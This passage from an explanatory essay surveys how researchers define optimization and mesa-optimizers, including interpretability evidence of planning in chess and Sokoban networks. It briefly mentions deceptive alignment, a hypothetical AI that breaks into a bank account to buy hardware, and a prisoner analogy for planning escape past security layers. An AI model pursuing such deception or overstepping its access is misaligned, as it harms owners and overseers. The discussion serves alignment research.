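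They were largely arguing about different things. Wentworth's reply gives a reason to expect general problem-solvers, but little reason to expect systems that generate and score many candidates, which is how the 2019 definition seems to describe mesa-optimizers. If he is right about what training produces, some of the most capable systems might not clearly count as mesa-optimizers.

### Looking inside trained networks

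Researchers have since examined networks that play games well to see whether they plan. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a network with a tree search written by programmers. They removed the tree search and kept the network, which processes a position once and outputs a probability for each legal move. The network alone still has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

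The researchers wanted positions where looking ahead was likely to matter, so they started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and a weaker version of it didn't. They then used activation patching. While the network processed a puzzle, they replaced its internal values for one square, at one layer, with values from a slightly altered position. If this greatly reduced the probability of the right move, the original values must have held information the network needed.

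The square to which the player would move next, after the opponent's reply, stood out. Interfering there in the tenth of the network's 15 layers lowered the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The most important of the 61 squares with no special role had a much smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent. The researchers also found a component that often carries information from that future square back to the square of the immediate move. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. A simple probe, a small model trained to read information from the network's internal values, identified the player's best next move after the opponent's reply with 92 per cent accuracy.

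This is good evidence that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. It is not evidence of selection, though, because the tests followed only the best line of play in each puzzle. A network that worked out one promising continuation without comparing it with others could produce the same results.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, came closer to showing a comparison. The study found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. It also gave evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves rather than one. Considering several sequences is only part of selection, which also requires scoring them by a common standard and choosing accordingly.

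It is also uncertain how far look-ahead determines Leela's moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead failed or worked normally and was then overridden. Its answer, given in the subtitle, is that "learned priors override look-ahead". A network like this can contain a planning mechanism without reliably acting on it, so finding the mechanism wouldn't be enough to predict the network's behaviour.

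The best evidence of evaluation comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network that plays on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. The network had no built-in model of the game or planning algorithm. It runs its computation three times before each move, which gives it some time to plan.

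"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The researchers studied a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. For each square, they trained probes to read from the network's internal values whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes did the same for the agent's own movements. The probes had only 160 parameters each and far outperformed probes given only the board, so the information was very probably in the network rather than computed by the probes.

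Together, the predictions for all the squares usually trace connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these paths change as the network computed. In one case, the network began with an obvious route that wouldn't work, then dropped it and built a longer one. It extended paths forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, which they compared to bidirectional search. When they altered the plans inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed to match. The plans also appeared during training at the same time as the agent's ability to do better with extra time to compute.

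This agent is a strong candidate for a mesa-optimizer, since it forms possible plans, rejects bad ones and acts on what remains. However, the evidence that it evaluates plans is qualitative and comes from watching examples. The probes also read out plans rather than scores, so they don't identify the explicitly represented objective that the definition requires. The result also doesn't refute the 2022 argument about gradient descent, because Sokoban levels vary widely and offer few shortcuts, much like the randomized mazes that were an exception to that argument.

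Bush and colleagues saw a parallel between the Sokoban agent and DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, which corrects itself in its written reasoning. A model that writes out one approach, rejects it and tries another is generating and evaluating options in readable text. But the parallel is only with what the model writes, whereas the researchers could change a plan inside the Sokoban agent's network and see the agent carry out the new one.

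## Other definitions of optimization

Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimizer by its internal mechanism. Other researchers have defined optimization by its effect on the world, or have kept to mechanisms but classified them differently.

### Two senses of "optimizer"

In August 2019 Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, pointed out that people already used "optimizer" in two senses. It could mean a program that solves a formally specified problem, such as a linear program solver that works out how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most from limited materials. It could also mean a system that reliably pushes its surroundings in some direction, as people do.

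Either can exist without the other. If someone connects the factory solver to a video game, there is no reason to expect its outputs to win the game. A simple reinforcement learning agent, which keeps a table of how well each action works in each situation, will eventually play to win, but Skalse thought that this agent runs no optimization algorithm.

Skalse worried that arguments about AI risk conflated the two senses. He found an example in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that a powerful AI built only as a tool might search for better ways to do its computations and end up pursuing goals in the world. Skalse thought the last step needed an explanation. A commenter suggested that an AI looking for the fastest program to answer a question might consider one that breaks into a bank account, buys more hardware and runs the calculation on that. If the AI ranked programs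 by how soon it expected an answer, it could choose this one. Skalse replied that this depends on the AI's design, and the commenter agreed that ranking programs by a fixed formula for running time would avoid the problem.

Demski commented that he "pretty strongly" thought Skalse's distinction was the same as his between selection and control, though his own might be slightly broader. The two distinctions agree on most cases but differ on a program that solves a formal problem by algebra. Such a program is an optimizer in Skalse's first sense, but it isn't doing selection because it never generates options to choose from.

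### The case for looking inside

Replying to Skalse, Hubinger said he used "optimizer" for the first sense and "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own actions. He preferred mechanistic definitions because he generally found them more useful, for example in identifying which mechanisms a given failure requires. Any search has an objective, so an optimizer in the first sense alone can have the wrong one. Deceptive alignment probably requires a system to be an optimizer in the second sense too. A program of the first kind is unlikely to turn itself into one of the second kind, but gradient descent could turn it into one.

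He said on AXRP that behavioural definitions were not necessarily wrong, but that they don't help anyone estimate how often training will produce optimizers. He also accepted that his own definition might not cover every model worth worrying about.

### Whether people qualify

Matthew Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) argued that the definition does not fit its best-known example, humans, whom researchers often describe as mesa-optimizers produced by evolution. Barnett thought most human optimization was implicit. He suggested that people usually consider at most three or four alternatives when deciding what to do, after habits and rules of thumb have settled most of the decision. He also doubted that the brain compares those alternatives against an explicit objective.

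One commenter replied that the 9/11 attackers must have explicitly searched through plans. Barnett granted that terrorist organizations might do so, but said he was talking about ordinary activities like finding food or working at a job.

Another commenter answered with an example about three prisoners. Alice thinks about escape all the time. Carol never does, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape. Bob's psychology is closer to Carol's, but a prison architect should treat him like Alice. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90 per cent of the time, Carol has a one in 100,000 chance of finding them all open, whereas Bob will plan for a moment when all five fail together.

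This seems a good answer to the point that people rarely search, because the 2019 definition doesn't require a system to search all the time. Hubinger took a similar view on AXRP, saying that people clearly plan at least sometimes, and may use planning to revise the habits they follow the rest of the time. He considered them mesa-optimizers, though not a central example. Barnett's doubt about the objective is harder to answer. He took "explicit" to mean that someone could easily extract the objective, and predicted that extracting a coherent one from a brain would be very difficult.

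His other example was a maze game in which an agent earns rewards by opening chests, and needs keys to open them. When keys are scarce, heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn rewards, so training may produce a network that does only that. It can follow a wall until it sees a key, then move towards the key. In a maze with plenty of keys and few chests, it will keep collecting keys it can't use. The network competently pursues the wrong thing but does hardly any internal search. Barnett proposed talking about "malign generalization" instead, where a trained system does something in new situations that is worse than failing completely.

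Rohin Shah agreed that the definition was too narrow but wanted to keep the idea of a goal. He distinguished three levels of worry. The broadest is that a system generalizes badly in any way, and the narrowest is that it contains an explicit search, world model and objective. He wanted researchers to focus on the middle level, where it makes sense to describe the system as pursuing a goal, but the wrong one. He defined goals using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. By that standard, the maze network's goal is to collect keys.

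Shah's reason was practical. Researchers who accept the 2019 definition might try to make AI safe by finding the mesa-objective in a network's weights and checking it. The maze network may contain no such objective. Mikulik, who was willing to drop the claim that trained agents are optimizers, also wrote an explanation of inner alignment that gave less attention to the mechanism of optimization. More than a year later he still recommended it as a complement to the 2019 paper, partly for that reason.

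Hubinger's green arrow example poses a problem for Shah's approach, because an agent that seeks keys and one that seeks open chests can behave alike in training. Hubinger's approach could in principle tell them apart beforehand, but only if the network contains an objective that can be read.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives the most developed definition by behaviour. It defines optimization for a whole physical system, including both what is changing and what is changing it, rather than identifying one object as the optimizer. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed.

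Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, x = 1, and tries to lower the quantity (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2. At each step it works out the slope of that quantity and moves a short way downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The first slope is −4, so the guess rises to 1.004. After about 1,300 steps it has settled at 1.41421. Now suppose someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running. The slope there is 84, so the next guess is 2.916 and the one after that is about 2.840. The guess keeps falling until it settles at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important variable.

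*The ground of optimization* says that the starting guess can be any number, but that isn't true of this code. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops. A guess of −1 leads to the negative root, −1.41421. A guess of 30 gives such a steep slope that the next guess is about −78, and the guesses then get further away at every step. The basin around √2 runs from just above 0 to nearly 16. This mistake about the example doesn't undermine the definition, since Flint says that every basin has an edge.

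Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system. They always come to rest, but if someone moves one of them, they will come to rest somewhere else.

A tree does qualify. Flint imagines one in a sealed region 100 metres across, with soil and air. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree is fully grown. There are many of these, because the branches can divide in many ways, but they are a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the same atoms. The basin contains every arrangement with a living tree, including one with only a seed in the ground. If someone cuts off a branch or moves some soil, the tree still grows towards full size, and it may even grow a new trunk after being cut down. Nobody can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it optimizes. The DNA is not a separate optimizer, because it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and every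 cell has its own copy.

A bottle cap does not qualify as an optimizing system because its basin is no larger than its target set. Water stays in the bottle only if it is already there, and a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver, Filan's other example, is the optimizer, and compares this to asking whether a car's fuel pump does the driving. For Flint, the optimizing system is a person earning money together with the surrounding economy, and the liver is something the person needs for this.

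Optimization on this account comes in degrees. A ball in a valley will roll to the bottom even if someone pushes it, so this counts as optimization, but a barrier can stop the ball. Adding a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. This robustness is close to the "control power" that Demski hoped someone would measure, since thermostats have some of it and bottle caps have none. Flint suggests counting the kinds of disturbance a system can survive and how large they can be, but gives no formula for combining them.

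Flint's category includes both of Demski's typical cases, the missile pursuing its target and the computer running a search. It also includes the ball in the valley, which Demski would probably have placed near the bottle cap because it has no sensors and cannot correct anything. A critical review of *The ground of optimization* argues that Flint's category is far too broad for thinking about AI risk. It would cover both bacteria spreading through a population and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions. The review attributes this to the definition leaving out learning, which lets an agent steer towards an outcome in many possible worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

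Inner alignment also concerns one part of a system, the trained model, and Flint declines to assign optimization to parts. To address this, Shah proposed in a comment that an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns the whole into an optimizing system for the desired outcome. He then argued that deep learning needs too many examples to learn every task separately, so if it produces a general AI, it will do so by producing a system that can take on new tasks itself. His argument implies that the learned system would optimize in Flint's sense, but not that it would search. This explains how Shah could also think it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would meet the 2019 definition.

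### Whether searchers are a subset

Flint's category covers behaviour, while the 2019 definition covers a mechanism, internal search. A reviewer of *Selection vs Control* proposed that every system with this mechanism also has the behaviour, which would make internal search a subset of Flint's optimizing systems. He regarded the difference between structure and behaviour as more important than Demski's distinction.

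A commenter objected that a search always works within some model of the world. If the model is wrong, the search may find plans that are excellent by its own standard but optimize nothing outside itself, like a robot planning its route with an out-of-date floor plan. The reviewer answered that the search still pushes the computer's memory towards the small set of states that contain a good plan. This answer preserves the subset claim only if the system is defined as the computer itself, and what happens outside the computer usually matters more for safety.

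The commenter also objected that some optimizers don't work by repeated improvement. Suppose a program has to minimize 3x² − 12x + 20. It can calculate the slope, 6x − 12, set it to zero and find that x is 2. There is no first guess for it to improve. The reviewer suggested treating the computer's initial state as the starting point, since the calculation is still a path through the computer's possible states. But Flint also requires recovery from disturbances. If someone changes the 12 to 18 halfway through, the program will answer 3 and never correct itself.

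This shows that Flint's definition leaves out some solvers, but it doesn't refute the subset claim, because a program that solves an equation this way isn't searching either. An exhaustive search is a better test of that claim. Suppose a program goes through 1,000 routes and remembers the shortest so far, along with its length. If someone replaces the remembered length with zero before the program reaches the shortest route, it will reject every remaining route and return the wrong one. It can recover from other disturbances, such as someone replacing the remembered route with a longer one. Since Flint doesn't require robustness to everything, whether this search qualifies depends on which disturbances count. The reviewer himself saw a similar gap in the definition, which doesn't say how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be.

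### Other ways to divide mechanisms

John Wentworth thought Demski's examples were better divided by where the search takes place. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, he imagines someone looking through a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. They could compare the rocks on a balance, keeping the best so far. Or they could weigh each rock, enter the results in a spreadsheet and search the numbers. The algorithm is the same, but the first search uses the rocks themselves and the second uses the spreadsheet as a map of them.

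Making the map takes extra work and can introduce errors, for example if the scale drifts. But someone can make it before knowing the task, then use it for many tasks. Wentworth suggested that this is why systems that search a map seem more powerful and more like agents.

The person with the balance is doing selection in Demski's sense, because they try every option and only the final choice matters, but Wentworth would group them with the thermostat. He also noted that evolution counts as selection for Demski, although it works on real organisms. One commenter doubted that there was any real distinction, because a map is itself a physical thing. It is, but unlike the rocks themselves, a spreadsheet describing them can be wrong.

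In December 2022, Beren Millidge divided optimization into direct and amortised, according to when the work is done. Direct optimization works out an answer to each problem as it comes up, like a navigation app calculating a route. Amortised optimization uses many past problems to learn a function that goes straight from a problem to a good answer, like a taxi driver who knows the way. Demski's category of control can include both kinds. A missile that calculates an interception course from its current readings seems closer to direct optimization, while one whose network learned to imitate good flights would be amortised. Demski would class both as controllers, and neither needs to search.

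Raymond Douglas is more interested in where competent behaviour comes from. *Optimisation* contrasts a hacker, who breaks into a computer system by predicting what will work, with a population of bacteria that becomes resistant to antibiotics because the susceptible bacteria die. Douglas warns that people tend to see intention in both. They may then expect a product of selection to handle new situations as well as a planner would, or overlook how much optimization went into it because they see no computation.

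Douglas's "selective" category differs from Demski's selection. Douglas calls a tree search that plays Connect Four predictive because it predicts where moves will lead, but Demski would call it selection because it compares the moves. Douglas also counts behaviour as predictive if a designer produced it using prediction, which would seem to include the behaviour of an ordinary thermostat. The objection that gradient descent has no population of candidates matters more for Douglas than for Demski, because if gradient descent works differently from evolution, its products may not share the weaknesses that Douglas expects of selected things. Commenters noticed that a mesa-optimizer involves both categories, because it is a predictive process produced by a selective one.

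### Yudkowsky's current wording

Yudkowsky revised the LessWrong wiki's page on *Optimization* in May 2026. It now describes optimization as "a viewpoint we take on a process", useful when supposing that the process has a target makes its outcome easier to predict. Someone who plays against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its next move but can be fairly sure that it will win. To predict where a ball rolling down a complicated mountain will stop, however, it helps to follow the slope from point to point. Supposing that the ball's target is the bottom would give the wrong answer whenever it gets stuck in a hollow. Yudkowsky therefore regards Stockfish as more of an optimizer than the ball.

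In 2008 he had already required that calling something an optimizer should improve predictions, and the new wording makes this requirement central. It differs from Flint's definition on the ball, which qualifies for Flint wherever the valley reliably returns it to the bottom. This behavioural test also does not capture Demski's distinction, since an observer may predict a missile's hit and a chess program's win in the same way. But the page adds a mechanistic test, that an optimization process searches for actions and plans that it predicts will hit the target. A missile that steers by formula passes the behavioural test but fails the mechanistic one. Natural selection also fails the mechanistic test because it predicts nothing, although the page calls it an optimizer.

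### Where the standard comes from

Richard Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) makes an argument about how selection and control fit together, though it doesn't define optimization. It compares a chief executive, who keeps a company on course, with a student who wants to become one. The student is too far from the goal to steer towards it and first has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that control may be the outer process at the highest level, even though selection looks like the outer process in this example, with control inside it. People choose plans by standards, and he thinks those standards come from a form of control, in which people constantly adjust their lives to maintain an idea of themselves, such as "I'm a good person".

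A commenter objected that the student was doing control all along in Demski's sense, because the student can have only one career. A dancer who learned six dances and let a coach pick the best would be doing something closer to selection. The objection seems too strict, because a student who compares plans is doing much the same as a chess program that compares possible moves. The program also plays only one move at a time, but *Selection vs Control* still treats that comparison as selection inside a controller.

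Ngo's proposal about goals bears more directly on the 2019 definition, which assumes an objective that can score any option. He suggests that many goals are more like a picture of how things should be. An architect may have a detailed idea of the perfect cathedral, and always know which change would bring the building closer to it, without being able to say how much worse one flawed cathedral is than another. A missile likewise steers toward its target without calculating how bad it would be to miss on either side. If trained models have goals like this, researchers could find a goal represented inside a model without finding the scoring function that the definition describes. Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate", and he doesn't say how to recognize such a goal in a network.
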